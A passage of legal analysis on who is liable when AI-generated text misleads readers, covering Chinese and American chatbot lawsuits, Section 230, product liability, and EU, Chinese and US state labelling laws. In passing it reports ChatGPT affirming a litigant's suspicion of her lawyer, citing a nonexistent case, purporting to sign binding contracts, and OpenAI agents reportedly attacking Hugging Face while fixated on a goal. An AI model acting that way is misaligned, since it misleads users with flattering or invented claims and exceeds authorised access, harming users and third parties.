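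This can be reconciled with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, where the airline put a chatbot on its website to tell customers about its services, and the chatbot misdescribed one of its fares. Liang was using a general chatbot, and no sensible user would think a company had authorised it to offer large sums to anyone who caught it making a mistake. A court could treat a shop's chatbot that offered a £20 refund quite differently.

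Liang also argued that the false information was itself a wrong. China's strict product liability rules would have made his case easier, but the court applied the ordinary fault rule in Article 1165 of the Civil Code. It classified generative AI as a service rather than a product because the output has no standardised, stable quality that anyone can inspect. It also thought that strict liability would overburden developers and hold back innovation. This is a policy argument, and one could as easily argue that strict liability would encourage developers to make their models more accurate.

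CTILS explain that the court then divided the developer's duty of care into three parts:

- **Prohibited content.** The developer must review toxic or illegal material strictly. It does not have to guarantee that everything else is accurate, since it could not feasibly check every answer on every subject.
- **Warnings.** It must tell users prominently that the content is AI-generated and may be wrong. If a professional question involves someone's personal safety or property, it must also give a conspicuous warning at the appropriate moment.
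- **Technical measures.** It must use the methods that are standard in the industry, so that the system is at least as reliable as the market average. Services such as healthcare and counselling have to meet a higher standard.

The developer had put warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the interface. It had also completed the security assessments that Chinese regulators require, and it produced evidence of several layers of safeguards. The court found that the developer was not at fault.

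The technical standard is generous to developers. If each need only be as reliable as the average, the whole industry can be careless, a result that American and Hong Kong courts rejected in cases involving tug owners and solicitors respectively. The duty to warn could be more demanding. A buyer who asked a chatbot about the rent of a £2.0m building would be asking a professional question with a lot of property at stake, and a line of small print on the welcome page might not be an adequate warning.

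Liang would probably have lost under any of these tests, because the false information did not affect any decision he made. If he had paid a deposit on a flat near the nonexistent campus, the court would have had to consider whether he should have heeded the warnings. Neither side appealed.

### *Craddock v. OpenAI*

The American owner of a bridal design business sued OpenAI in the federal court for Northern California on 7 July 2026. She had bought a premium ChatGPT subscription in 2025 to help with strategy and documents. ChatGPT drafted confidentiality agreements for her to send to manufacturers, and she says they were "incomplete, inconsistent, or insufficiently qualified" and left her designs less well protected than she believed (Daily Journal, *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance*, 2026).

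One night in July 2025, she questioned ChatGPT from midnight until 5 a.m. about whether it was telling the truth. She asked it to sign contracts promising to be truthful and keep her information confidential. It replied with what it called a binding electronic signature under a federal law passed in 2000.

She accuses OpenAI of negligent and intentional misrepresentation, failure to warn, breach of those contracts, and violations of consumer law in California and Colorado. Her misrepresentation claim avoids some of the difficulties the building's buyer would face, because she paid OpenAI, used the product herself, and complains partly that OpenAI presented it as an assistant capable of giving reliable advice. She also says that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to write in the first person with an air of human authority, knowing that paying customers would rely on it.

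The contract claim looks much weaker. Under the 2000 statute, a contract formed by an "electronic agent" can be valid, but only if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. The statute doesn't settle whether ChatGPT's signature was OpenAI's, and a California court might well agree with the Hangzhou judges that it was not.

OpenAI could not be reached for comment two days after the suit was filed, and the court does not appear to have ruled on the claims. One likely defence is the argument OpenAI made in the Nippon Life case, that users agree not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice. It could also argue that someone who spends five hours questioning a chatbot's honesty already doubts it. That argument would be particularly damaging if she sent out the agreements after that night.

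Proving a financial loss may be her biggest problem, because a weak confidentiality agreement causes no loss until someone exploits the weakness. The newspaper's account mentions "commercial risk and delay" and vulnerable intellectual property, but no manufacturer who copied a dress and no sum of money.

Robin Feldman, a law professor in San Francisco, told the newspaper that courts in such cases have to decide whether AI models are more like libraries or more like "active advisors or participants". ChatGPT drafted agreements between this business and its suppliers, which a library does not do.

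### *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*

In the other American case, Nippon Life (2026), an American insurer with a Japanese parent sued OpenAI in the federal court in Chicago on 4 March 2026. The insurer never used ChatGPT, but it says that ChatGPT helped someone else to keep suing it.

Graciela Dela Torre sued Nippon Life for disability benefits and settled in January 2024. A year later she regretted settling, but her lawyer told her that she had released her claims and could not reopen the case. According to the complaint, she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT answered that he was. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case, followed by 21 more motions. In February 2025 the judge refused to reopen it, so she added Nippon Life to a second lawsuit, in which she has filed 44 motions and similar requests. In one document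 she cited *Carr v. Gateway*, but Nippon Life says no case with that name and citation exists.

Nippon Life could not sue for misrepresentation, because nothing that ChatGPT wrote had deceived it. It pleads three other claims:

- interference with contract, because OpenAI supposedly induced Dela Torre to break the settlement agreement;
- abuse of process, because OpenAI supposedly helped her to use the courts for harassment;
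- unlicensed practice of law.

It wants $300,000 for its legal costs, $10m in punitive damages, and an order stopping OpenAI from practising law in Illinois.

Interference with contract is an intentional tort that protects financial interests, so a claimant who has lost only money does not need to establish a duty of care, as they would in negligence. However, Nippon Life has to prove that OpenAI knew about the settlement and intentionally caused the breach.

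OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case in May 2026. In its filing, quoted in RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*, it called ChatGPT a research aid that "advances access to justice in courts". OpenAI argued that Dela Torre had the right to represent herself and to use a tool to do it, and that the judge in her cases should deal with any bad arguments. It also argued that ChatGPT, which predicts likely sequences of words, cannot know about an agreement or intend anyone to break it.

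Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, criticizes OpenAI for describing its product both as good enough to write legal briefs and as a mere predictor of words. The two descriptions do not really conflict, since a product can do a task without understanding it. Nippon Life's better reply is that it is suing OpenAI, not ChatGPT. It says that OpenAI showed the necessary intent in how it trained the model, and that OpenAI knew about Dela Torre's conversations because it monitors chats. Nippon Life has also cited OpenAI's report on its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. In a separate statement about the attack, OpenAI described the agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal.

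The argument about monitoring seems weak. Scanning chats for dangerous content with software does not make anyone at OpenAI aware of a particular insurance settlement. Nippon Life relies on *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), in which a programmer sold software that played World of Warcraft automatically, in breach of the players' agreements with the game's owner. The programmer knew that the owner prohibited the software, which had no other use, whereas ChatGPT has many other uses. The UKJT draws much the same distinction between narrow and general tools under English law.

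The claim about practising law has a technical weakness. A 1917 Illinois statute specifically bars corporations from providing legal services, but Kalish points out that Nippon Life sued under an older one aimed at unlicensed individuals. Nippon Life also draws attention in its complaint to OpenAI's change to its terms on 29 October 2025, which prohibited using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice. Dela Torre had been using ChatGPT for nine months by then.

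Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that the case should be about product design. On that view, OpenAI could have built ChatGPT to refuse to give legal conclusions about a user's own situation, and its liability should depend on its failure to do so rather than on what the chatbot said in one conversation. This would give courts a single standard for the whole system. But such refusals would deprive people who can't afford a lawyer of help that is often correct. The essay also does not discuss a more basic obstacle, that product liability does not normally cover purely financial losses such as Nippon Life's legal fees.

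The motion to dismiss was still pending on 9 October 2026.

### Section 230

American developers may also have a defence that their English competitors lack. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". It protects social networks from liability for their users' defamatory posts, and can also defeat a claim for negligent misrepresentation if someone else made the false statement.

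Whether Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects a developer depends on who provided the AI-generated text. The Act defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a website loses its protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful.

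A developer could argue that its model only rearranges what other people wrote. *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016) gives this argument some support. Google's search results had run together text from two neighbouring court cases, so that a man's name appeared directly after the words "indecency with a child". The appeals court held that section 230 protected Google, although its software had produced the misleading extract. But every word of that extract came from somebody else's page. Nobody else had written that the building's rent was £140,000, so it is difficult to identify another provider of that information. The developer's argument would be much stronger if the model had searched the web and accurately quoted a false rent from an estate agent's site.

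The company could also argue that the user provided the information by typing the question. That might work if the user had asked for a false statement, but a buyer who asks what the rent is has not contributed the wrong answer.

Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during the hearing of *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023) that section 230 would not protect new content generated by AI. The Supreme Court then decided the case without interpreting the section, and no American appeals court seems to have settled the point. Even if section 230 does protect developers, it will not cover what they say about their own products, so claimants like the bridal designer have good reason to complain about the marketing.

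Section 230 protects users of online services as well as providers, so an issuer might try to use it too. The operator of the website in version C could claim that "another" provider, the model's developer, supplied the rent figure. But the operator chose the building, wrote the prompt and published the result as its own team's research, so a court would probably find that it had helped to develop the information.

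### Mushrooms, charts and the First Amendment

The First Amendment's protection of free speech makes American courts reluctant to hold publishers liable for honest errors. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people sued the publisher of *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* after they consulted the book, picked and ate wild mushrooms, and needed liver transplants. The federal appeals court rejected their claims. It held that product liability law covers physical objects, not the ideas in a book. It also held that the publisher had not been negligent, because publishers have no duty to investigate whether their books are accurate unless they choose to take one on. The judges worried that such a duty would discourage publishers from printing anything risky.

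If readers who nearly died could not recover, an investor who overpaid by £300,000 has no obvious claim against a publisher. But a developer differs importantly from Putnam, which neither wrote nor edited the encyclopedia. The readers could have sued the encyclopedia's authors, whereas a model's text has no separate author to sue.

The court also distinguished earlier cases about aeronautical charts, in which courts had held the makers strictly liable for errors that led to plane crashes. It compared a chart to a compass, and the encyclopedia to a book about how to use one. It added that software might also count as a product if it fails to produce the result it was designed for. A tool that reads a lease and displays one number is fairly close to a chart, while a chatbot that discusses the property market at length is closer to the encyclopedia.

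Personal advice also gets less protection than publishing. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the publisher of an investment newsletter did not need to register as an investment adviser, because he sent every subscriber the same general comments, which were not tailored to anyone's circumstances. A chatbot given the buyer's budget, target yield and building does tailor its advice. Fraud gets no First Amendment protection.

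*Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned a 14-year-old boy in Florida who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025, the trial judge, Anne Conway, declined to hold at that early stage that the words were speech. She also allowed product defect claims to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties later agreed to settle, so no higher court reviewed her decision.

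In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court rejected a radio host's defamation claim over a false statement by ChatGPT. A journalist had asked it to summarise a lawsuit, and it wrongly said that the suit accused the host, Mark Walters, of embezzlement. The journalist soon discovered the error and did not publish the claim. Walters lost partly because he had not shown what a reasonable developer would have done differently. The judge did not accept that releasing a model known to make mistakes was negligent in itself. The Hangzhou court took much the same view seven months later. To overcome this reasoning, a buyer suing a developer in negligence would need evidence of a specific precaution that the developer could have taken and did not, such as leaving unknown figures blank.

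### Why product liability rarely covers lost money

Under strict product liability, the buyer would not have to prove carelessness, because the manufacturer of a defective product is liable even if it took every precaution. Families have sued AI developers on this basis. McGuireWoods (2025) describes a suit over a user's death in which the claimants say that GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, was defectively designed and lacked adequate warnings. Someone who has lost only money faces a further obstacle, because product liability compensates for personal injury and property damage.

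The Supreme Court of California explained the limit in *Seely v. White Motor Co.* (1965). A man had bought a truck for his haulage business, but it bounced too violently for him to use it properly. He recovered the price and his lost profits only because the manufacturer had given him a warranty. Chief Justice Roger Traynor said that strict product liability was meant for physical injuries. He reasoned that a manufacturer can reasonably be held responsible for the safety of its product, but should not have to guarantee the success of every customer's business unless it agrees to. Most American states now follow this rule. Even if a court treated a language model as a product, strict liability would not cover the buyer's £300,000 loss.

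In England, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers death, personal injury and damage to private property. The UKJT thinks that it generally applies to AI only when the AI is part of a physical product, such as a self-driving car, and not to software alone. Freshfields quote its conclusion that where the Act does not apply and no one is at fault, "the risk of harm lies where it falls", which here means on the buyer. The Law Commission, the official body that recommends law reform, is reviewing whether the Act should cover pure software. That change would not help the buyer unless the Act was also amended to cover other kinds of loss.

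The European Union's Directive 2024/2853 treats software as a product, including AI systems, whether people install it or use it over the internet. The directive applies to products that manufacturers put on the market after 9 December 2026. It also makes claims easier to prove, because a court can order the developer to disclose evidence and can presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to show.

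The directive does not help someone who has only lost money. It lets individuals claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used even partly for them. Its preamble states that pure economic loss should not by itself trigger liability. If a faulty AI system erased someone's family photographs, they could claim the cost of recovering them under the directive, but an investor who lost £300,000 because of a false rent figure could not claim for that loss.

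European claimants can still sue under national contract law and fault-based tort law, but those rules vary by country. In Germany, for instance, a reader without a contract would usually have to prove intentional harm. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove in claims about AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The directive would have let each country decide which losses a claimant could recover, so it would not have given the German reader a claim for a careless error.

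## Laws that require disclosure, and what breaking them proves

The common law rarely requires an issuer to disclose that a machine wrote its text, but some legislation now does. China introduced a broad labelling rule in September 2025, and since 2 August 2026 Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required labels on some published text. These laws rely mainly on regulators and fines, and include little on compensating readers. A buyer who overpaid because of an unlabelled memorandum has to find a way to use the breach in an ordinary civil claim.

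### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 does not require a label on every use of AI, as PayTechLaw's *AI Act* points out. Three of its duties concern text:

- **Conversations.** The developer of a system that interacts directly with people must design it to tell them that they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious.
- **Hidden marks.** The developer of a system that generates text must mark the output so that software can detect its origin.
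- **Visible labels.** An issuer that publishes machine-generated text to inform the public on a matter of public interest must disclose that a machine generated it. This duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

These duties took effect on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union amended the Act to give developers whose systems were already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output. An issuer need not label text it published before 2 August, but it must label text it generated before that date and published afterwards.

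The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) give the fullest account of these duties. The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

The European Commission reads the exception for obvious conversations narrowly. The exception applies only if an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt that they were dealing with an AI, and knowing that chatbots exist is not enough. A notice in the terms and conditions does not satisfy the duty, and neither does calling the chatbot an "assistant". One prominent notice at the start is usually enough, but in riskier settings, such as financial advice, the system will probably have to repeat it. A firm that commissions a chatbot and runs it under its own name counts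 as the developer for this purpose, so the operator of the website in version C could not leave this duty to its supplier.

The hidden marks are less useful to an ordinary reader, who cannot see them. The developer must make a means of detection available, but only someone who already suspects the text is likely to use it. A summary of a lease must be marked, but corrected spelling and short sequences of numbers need not be. The marking duty would therefore not cover a tool that read a lease and returned only "£140,000", even though that figure in the memorandum cost the buyer £300,000.

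### Public interest and human review

According to the European Commission, text is "published" if a fairly large and indeterminate number of unrelated readers can access it, whether or not they pay. Professional correspondence and documents on a company's internal network do not count. The text must also be meant to convey knowledge, opinions or facts on a matter that is relevant to society and merits "public debate or scrutiny".

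Financial matters can qualify. The Commission's list of topics includes economic and financial developments that may be a subject of public debate, and one of its examples is a report with investor information on a listed company's website. Ordinary advertisements and product descriptions do not qualify unless they make claims about subjects such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. The test is whether the public has an interest in the subject, not how much a reader stands to lose, so the rent of one building does not become a public matter because a £2.0m purchase is at stake.

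The exception for reviewed text applies only if someone with relevant knowledge examines the substance and checks the facts, or an editor with power to change or reject the text exercises that power on substantive grounds. A spelling check, a quick approval or a review by another AI system is not enough. If the issuer has a model rewrite the text after the reviewer approves it, the exception no longer applies. A person or company must also hold ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, and the issuer should make that person or company's identity and contact details easy to find.

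An analyst who only improved a memorandum's style would not meet this standard, but one who checked its facts against the lease and other records probably would.

### Which versions of the memorandum need a label

Article 50 is not part of English law, but it can apply to an English issuer that foresees people in the EU using its text. Suppose the buyer is a company in Dublin.

In version A, a seller who emails the memorandum to one bidder has not published it. Posting it online counts as publication, but a court would probably regard it as advertising. A claim that the building was energy-efficient might bring the memorandum within the labelling rule, even though the invented rent would not.

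The seller may not have the duty to label. The European Commission says that a company which commissions an advertising agency, without controlling whether or how the agency uses AI, is not a professional user under the Act. By analogy, if the seller's estate agent used AI to generate the memorandum on its own initiative, any duty to label it would rest with the agent. English law would still usually treat the statement about the rent as the seller's too.

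The consultancy in version B has no duty to label the memorandum either, because advice to a client is not published text. The client would have to rely on the contract, or on a professional's general duty to be open about using AI.

The operator of the website in version C has clearly published the memorandum and cannot claim that anyone reviewed it. It is less clear that the memorandum concerns a matter of public interest, because few people besides investors, tenants and neighbours care about the rent of one building. A report on falling office rents across the city would be a much clearer case. The guidelines do not settle whether pages on the same website should be judged separately or together. The operator of a website with 50,000 memoranda might ask the regulator to judge each one separately, and the regulator could reply that together they inform the public about a whole property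 market.

If the buyer got the figure from the website's chatbot, the labelling rule would not apply, because nobody else could see the answer, but the rule on conversations would. So under EU law, someone typing questions into a chat window gets a clear warning, though they may well have guessed that a machine was answering, while someone reading a document "by our research team" may get none.

### Whether the rule protects readers from financial loss

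As Sierek notes in *Private Enforcement als Innovationshemmnis?*, the AI Act contains no express right to damages. The German statutes that accompany it contain none either. A claimant therefore has to rely on general law, which usually requires that the broken rule was meant to protect people like the claimant from the kind of harm they suffered.

Some of Article 50's purposes are public, such as protecting democratic debate, but the European Commission also mentions fraud, deception and overreliance on AI. In its summary, the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* adds that disclosure should help people "calibrate their trust and reliance on AI". Someone who loses money by trusting a text too much has suffered roughly the harm these passages describe.

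However, the rule is not meant to make text accurate, so the buyer should present the loss as the result of misplaced trust. Every kind of claim below also requires proof that a label would have changed what the buyer did, and many claimants will find that harder than the legal argument about the rule's purpose.

### Breach of statutory duty

In English law, breach of statutory duty is a separate tort, which does not always require carelessness. The claimant must show that Parliament imposed the duty to protect a limited class of people and intended them to be able to sue.

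The harm must also be of the kind the law was meant to prevent. In *Gorris v Scott* (1874), a shipowner carried sheep without the pens that regulations required, and a storm washed the sheep overboard. Pens would have saved them, but their owner lost his claim because the regulations were meant to prevent the spread of disease, not drowning. A publisher could similarly argue that a labelling rule is meant to prevent deception about authorship, not mistakes about rent.

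English courts rarely infer a private claim when a statute provides its own penalty. In *Campbell v Peter Gordon Joiners* (2016), an apprentice was injured by an electric saw, and his employer's insurance excluded such accidents. The employer was insolvent, so he sued the director responsible for its failure to insure. Compulsory insurance is meant to ensure that injured workers get paid, but the Supreme Court held by three to two that the director was not liable, because Parliament had provided only a criminal penalty. A reader of unlabelled text would have a weaker case than the apprentice, because a labelling law would protect the public in general rather than a limited class.

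The United Kingdom has no equivalent of Article 50. If Parliament passes one and wants readers to be able to sue for breaches, it will need to say so, as it did in section 138D of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. That section lets private persons claim for losses caused by breaches of many of the financial regulator's rules, including one that requires firms to communicate with customers fairly, clearly and without misleading them. An individual who lost savings because of a regulated firm's AI-generated description of a fund might be able to sue under this rule, but a company buying an office block could not, because the section generally excludes companies that lose money in the course of business.

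### Negligence per se

Many American courts treat breaking a safety statute as negligence in itself, a doctrine called negligence per se. The best-known example is *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), in which a car hit an unlit buggy at night and killed the buggy's driver. Cardozo held that driving the buggy without the lights required by statute was negligence, and that a jury could not excuse it by finding that the driver had been careful enough. He added that the missing light mattered only if it had contributed to the collision.

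Section 286 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* describes when a court may adopt a statute as the standard of care. The statute must be intended to protect a class of people that includes the claimant, and to protect the particular interest that was harmed from the kind of harm and hazard involved. The requirement about the claimant's interest is a problem for the buyer, whose loss is financial, because most successful cases involve bodily injury or property damage. A law requiring disclosure to consumers who receive financial advice from a chatbot would support a claim better than a general rule about online content.

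Even a suitable statute normally sets only the standard of care. The buyer would still have to prove that the website owed a duty of care covering purely financial loss, and the reader in version C usually cannot prove this.

### Protective laws in Germany

The buyer has a more promising argument under German law. Under § 823(2) of the Civil Code, anyone who culpably breaks a "protective law" must compensate the people that law protects. Carelessness is generally enough, and unlike § 823(1), the provision can cover purely financial loss.

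Sierek lists Article 50 among the rules whose breach should lead to private claims. The argument rests on the EU principle of effectiveness, which requires member states to make EU law work in practice. Private claims may be necessary if authorities cannot easily detect breaches, or if a rule creates duties between private parties. Both reasons apply to the labelling of text. An official reading 50,000 property memoranda cannot tell which ones a person reviewed, but a buyer who discovers that a rent figure was invented has a strong reason to investigate.

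But Sierek thinks a claim in contract will often be enough, without one in tort. Article 13 of the Act, for example, requires developers of high-risk systems to give their professional users enough information to interpret the output, and those users can sue under their contracts with the developer. Sierek would not also let outsiders sue under § 823(2), because a careless developer would then owe money to an unforeseeable number of people. Most of the German writers Sierek cites take the opposite view of Article 13.

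A reader of the website in version C has no contract, so contract law cannot fill the gap as it does for those professional users. On the other hand, the number of possible claimants is even harder to foresee. The decisions of the Court of Justice do not settle which point should prevail:

- In *Muñoz* (2002), it held that a trader must be able to enforce EU rules on the labelling of fruit against a competitor in the civil courts.
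- In *TÜV Rheinland* (2017), a case about defective breast implants, it largely left national law to decide whether patients could sue the body that had certified the manufacturer's quality system.
- In a 2023 case against Mercedes-Benz, it required member states to let buyers claim compensation for cars with unlawful emissions devices.

After the Mercedes-Benz decision, Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed car buyers to recover between 5% and 15% of the price under § 823(2), even if their loss was purely financial and the manufacturer had only been careless. But those buyers had paid for a car that came with the manufacturer's certificate of conformity, unlike the reader of a free website. A German court would probably hesitate to let such a reader recover damages without first referring the question to the EU Court of Justice.

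German competition law may let a research firm that pays human analysts sue a rival for gaining an unfair advantage by not labelling machine-written reports. The suit might stop the practice, but any damages would go to the firm that sued, not to the investor.

### A missing label as evidence

A court can take account of a broken rule without creating a new right to sue. A driver who breaks the Highway Code in England is not automatically liable for an accident, but the injured person can rely on the breach as evidence of negligence. A claimant could similarly use Article 50 as evidence of what a careful publisher does. That evidence would carry more weight against a firm with European readers than against one whose business was entirely English.

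The exception for reviewed text may be more useful to claimants than the labelling rule. Suppose the website in version C publishes an unlabelled report on the city's office market that contains an invented average rent. If the operator says the report needed no label because an expert had reviewed it, the claimant can ask how the expert checked the figure. If the operator admits that nobody reviewed the report, it also admits breaking Article 50. Neither answer establishes that the operator owed the claimant a duty of care, but if it did, either answer gives the claimant a good argument that the operator breached it.

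A labelling law can also affect what readers infer from a missing label. If most publishers comply, readers in Dublin may reasonably assume that a person wrote or fact-checked an unlabelled report on a public matter. That would strengthen the argument that an issuer's silence was a misrepresentation. It would not help the client in version B, since Article 50 gives clients no reason to expect a label on private advice.

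### Fines, compliance and compensation

A company that breaks Article 50 faces a fine of up to €15m or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower figure, so a website with a turnover of €2m could pay at most €60,000. The regulator considers the seriousness and consequences of the breach when setting the fine, but does not calculate each reader's loss.

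The readers receive none of this money. Fines collected by the European Union's AI Office, for example, go into the EU's general budget. A fine could even leave the buyer worse off if the firm cannot afford to pay both the fine and a judgment.

A complaint to the regulator can still be worthwhile, because an investigation may uncover records that a private claimant would struggle to obtain. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain. When the AI Office decides to impose a fine, it must publish the decision and name the parties. Its powers mainly concern developers that run applications on their own models, so a buyer complaining about a small property website would normally deal with a national authority.

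Complying with a disclosure law does not prove that the issuer took care. The European Commission stresses that meeting the transparency duties does not show that an AI system or its output is lawful. An issuer could correctly label a memorandum that nobody had checked. Under section 288C of the American Restatement, a person who obeys a statute can still be found negligent if a reasonable person would have taken additional precautions. Following the EU's voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling does not prove care either, and it does not even create a presumption of compliance with Article 50.

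Compliance can still help a defendant with other parts of the claim. It removes any allegation that the defendant concealed authorship, and it may make a reader's trust in the figure look less reasonable.

### China's labelling measures

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025. They cover ordinary text as well as images, audio and video. They have no public-interest test and no exception for human review. A writing tool or chatbot must put a visible notice at the beginning, the end or a suitable point in the text. The developer must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata.

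People who post AI-generated content online must declare it. Platforms must check for the hidden label and tell readers whether a post is AI-generated, possibly AI-generated or suspected of being AI-generated, depending on the evidence. A platform could therefore label a property report even if the person who posted it did not declare it, whereas Article 50 does not require platforms to do this.

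The Measures would probably cover the report in version C if someone posted it on a Chinese platform. They would give the client in version B less protection. On request, a developer can give a user a copy without the visible notice if it explains the user's responsibilities and keeps records for at least six months. A consultancy could then send that copy privately to its client without a declaration, since the duty to declare applies to publishing online.

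The Measures leave penalties to existing laws and do not create a right to damages. A reader who lost money would normally have to prove fault. In the chatbot case, the Hangzhou Internet Court counted the warnings in the developer's favour, so a missing warning could presumably count against a developer. But the missing warning would still have to have affected what the reader did.

### Disclosure laws in American states

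California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50, does not apply to the memorandum. The Act's definition of generative AI includes systems that write text, but its disclosure duties cover only images, video and audio. Other state laws do cover text, mostly in conversations.

| Law | What it covers | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| **California AI Transparency Act** | Images, video and audio from large AI services | State and local government lawyers |
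| **California bot law, 2018** | Automated online accounts that hide their nature to deceive people about a sale or a vote | No express private claim |
| **California companion chatbot law, 2025** | Chatbots for social company that a user could mistake for a person | Injured users can sue |
| **Utah AI disclosure law, amended 2025** | Chatbots whose users ask, and some high-risk advice from licensed professions | The state's consumer protection agency |
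| **Maine chatbot law, 2025** | Chatbots that a consumer could mistake for a person | The state, and some consumers |

Utah's law comes closest to addressing the buyer's problem, because its high-risk category includes personalised financial advice that someone could rely on for a significant personal decision. A licensed professional must disclose the use of AI in such a conversation even if the client doesn't ask. But the duty applies to a client's interaction with an AI, so it would not obviously cover a finished memorandum sent by email.

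Maine treats a breach of its chatbot law as an unfair trade practice. Consumers can sue over such practices if they lose money on something they bought mainly for personal, family or household use, so an investor in a commercial building cannot sue on this basis.

California's bot law requires an intent to mislead, so a claimant who can prove a breach may already have most of a fraud claim. The breach could also support a claim under the state's unfair competition statute, but that statute allows restitution, not damages. A court could order a seller to return a buyer's money, but it could not make a similar order against the free website in version C, because the website never had the claimant's money.

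The companion chatbot law shows how a legislature can provide for private enforcement. An injured user can claim actual damages or $1,000 for each violation, whichever is greater. The law excludes chatbots that businesses use only for customer service, and nothing in it suggests a wider right for people who relied on property research.

### What the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have changed

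The European Commission's withdrawn proposal for an AI Liability Directive addressed some of these difficulties of proof. Kullas and Harta explain in *KI-Haftung* that it covered fault-based non-contractual claims for damage caused by an AI system. It would therefore not have covered the client's contract claim in version B.

The proposal would have let a court order a developer or professional user to disclose evidence about a high-risk system, once the claimant showed the claim was plausible. If the defendant refused, the court could presume that the defendant had breached the relevant duty of care. This would have helped the buyer little, because writing property memoranda is not one of the AI Act's high-risk uses.

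Its rule on causation reached further. A court could have presumed a link between a defendant's fault and the AI's output if three conditions were met:

- the defendant had broken a duty whose direct purpose was to protect against the damage that occurred;
- the breach had probably influenced the output;
- the claimant had proved that the output led to the damage.

For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court thought the link excessively difficult to prove.

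Suppose an issuer carelessly failed to tell the model to leave unknown rents blank. If the issuer owed the necessary duty, the presumption might have spared the buyer from proving that this instruction would have prevented the false figure. It would not have helped with a missing label, because a label cannot change what the model has already written. The buyer would still have had to prove that the false rent led to the purchase.

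Under the proposal's preamble, the directive need not cover damage resulting from a person's own assessment and action when the AI only provided information or advice. The buyer read a memorandum and decided to pay £2.0m, so the directive would probably not have applied to the claim even if it had become law.

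## How far a label or disclaimer protects the defendant

An issuer that labels its text as AI-generated, or disclaims responsibility for it, usually wants both to comply with a disclosure law and to have a defence if a reader loses money. Whether it has that defence depends mostly on the wording of the notice and on whether the reader could have seen the notice before paying.

### What a notice can do

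A notice can help the defendant in three ways:

- **Preventing an assumption of responsibility.** Heller's words "without responsibility" did this in *Hedley Byrne*, so the bank never owed the advertising agency a duty of care.
- **Making reliance unreasonable.** A buyer who has read that nobody checked the rent has little excuse for paying £2.0m on the strength of it.
- **Excluding liability.** The defendant owed a duty and broke it, but the notice says that it need not pay, or caps the amount.

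A "Written by AI" label identifies the source of a text. It mainly affects reliance, because it gives the reader a reason to doubt the figures. It may also suggest that the issuer is only passing the text on. But the label does not exclude liability. For example, a bank that uses software to write its customers' statements must still get the balances right.

The disclaimer "We accept no responsibility for accuracy" is meant to show that the firm has not assumed responsibility and to exclude liability. It does little to make reliance unreasonable, because firms print the same words on careful human work and the words give the reader no idea how likely an error is. It also may not cover every false statement, because courts tend to read an ambiguous disclaimer against the party invoking it. A notice about "the figures in this document" would probably not cover a false statement that the document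 was written "by our research team".

### Passing on text as AI output

The UKJT's most helpful conclusion for defendants is that someone who merely passes on AI output, identified as such, is probably not responsible for its accuracy. Slaughter and May's summary applies this to people who have no knowledge or belief about the information. This conclusion fits the ordinary law of misstatement. A person who says "the rent is £140,000" is making a claim about the building, but one who says "I asked a chatbot, and it gave £140,000" is only reporting, truthfully, what the chatbot produced.

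The seller in version A could not easily use this argument, because it has been collecting £119,000 a year from the tenant. If its managers knew that and sent out the higher figure anyway, they would be dishonest even with an AI label. The consultancy in version B may know nothing about the rent, but its client is paying it to find out. The argument suits the website in version C best, provided it drops the claim about a research team.

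The condition about knowledge has the awkward effect of favouring an operator that never tests its model. An operator that has found that 2% of its rent figures are invented knows something about their accuracy, and a reader could argue that it should have disclosed this. The safest course for that operator is to publish the error rate beside the label, which would also be more useful to readers than the label alone.

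A label's effect also depends on what else the firm says. A firm that introduces its chatbot as "your property adviser" holds it out as speaking for the firm, regardless of the small print. The blog robolawyer (2026), which advises start-ups on the UKJT's January draft, recommends clear warnings that content is AI-generated and may be wrong, along with human review, fact-checking and fast corrections. It also raises the question of whether presenting AI output in the company's own voice creates extra responsibility.

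### English controls on exclusion

Under section 2 of the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business can exclude liability for negligently causing financial loss only if the exclusion is reasonable, which the business has to prove. The Act covers notices as well as contract terms, so it can apply even where the parties have no contract.

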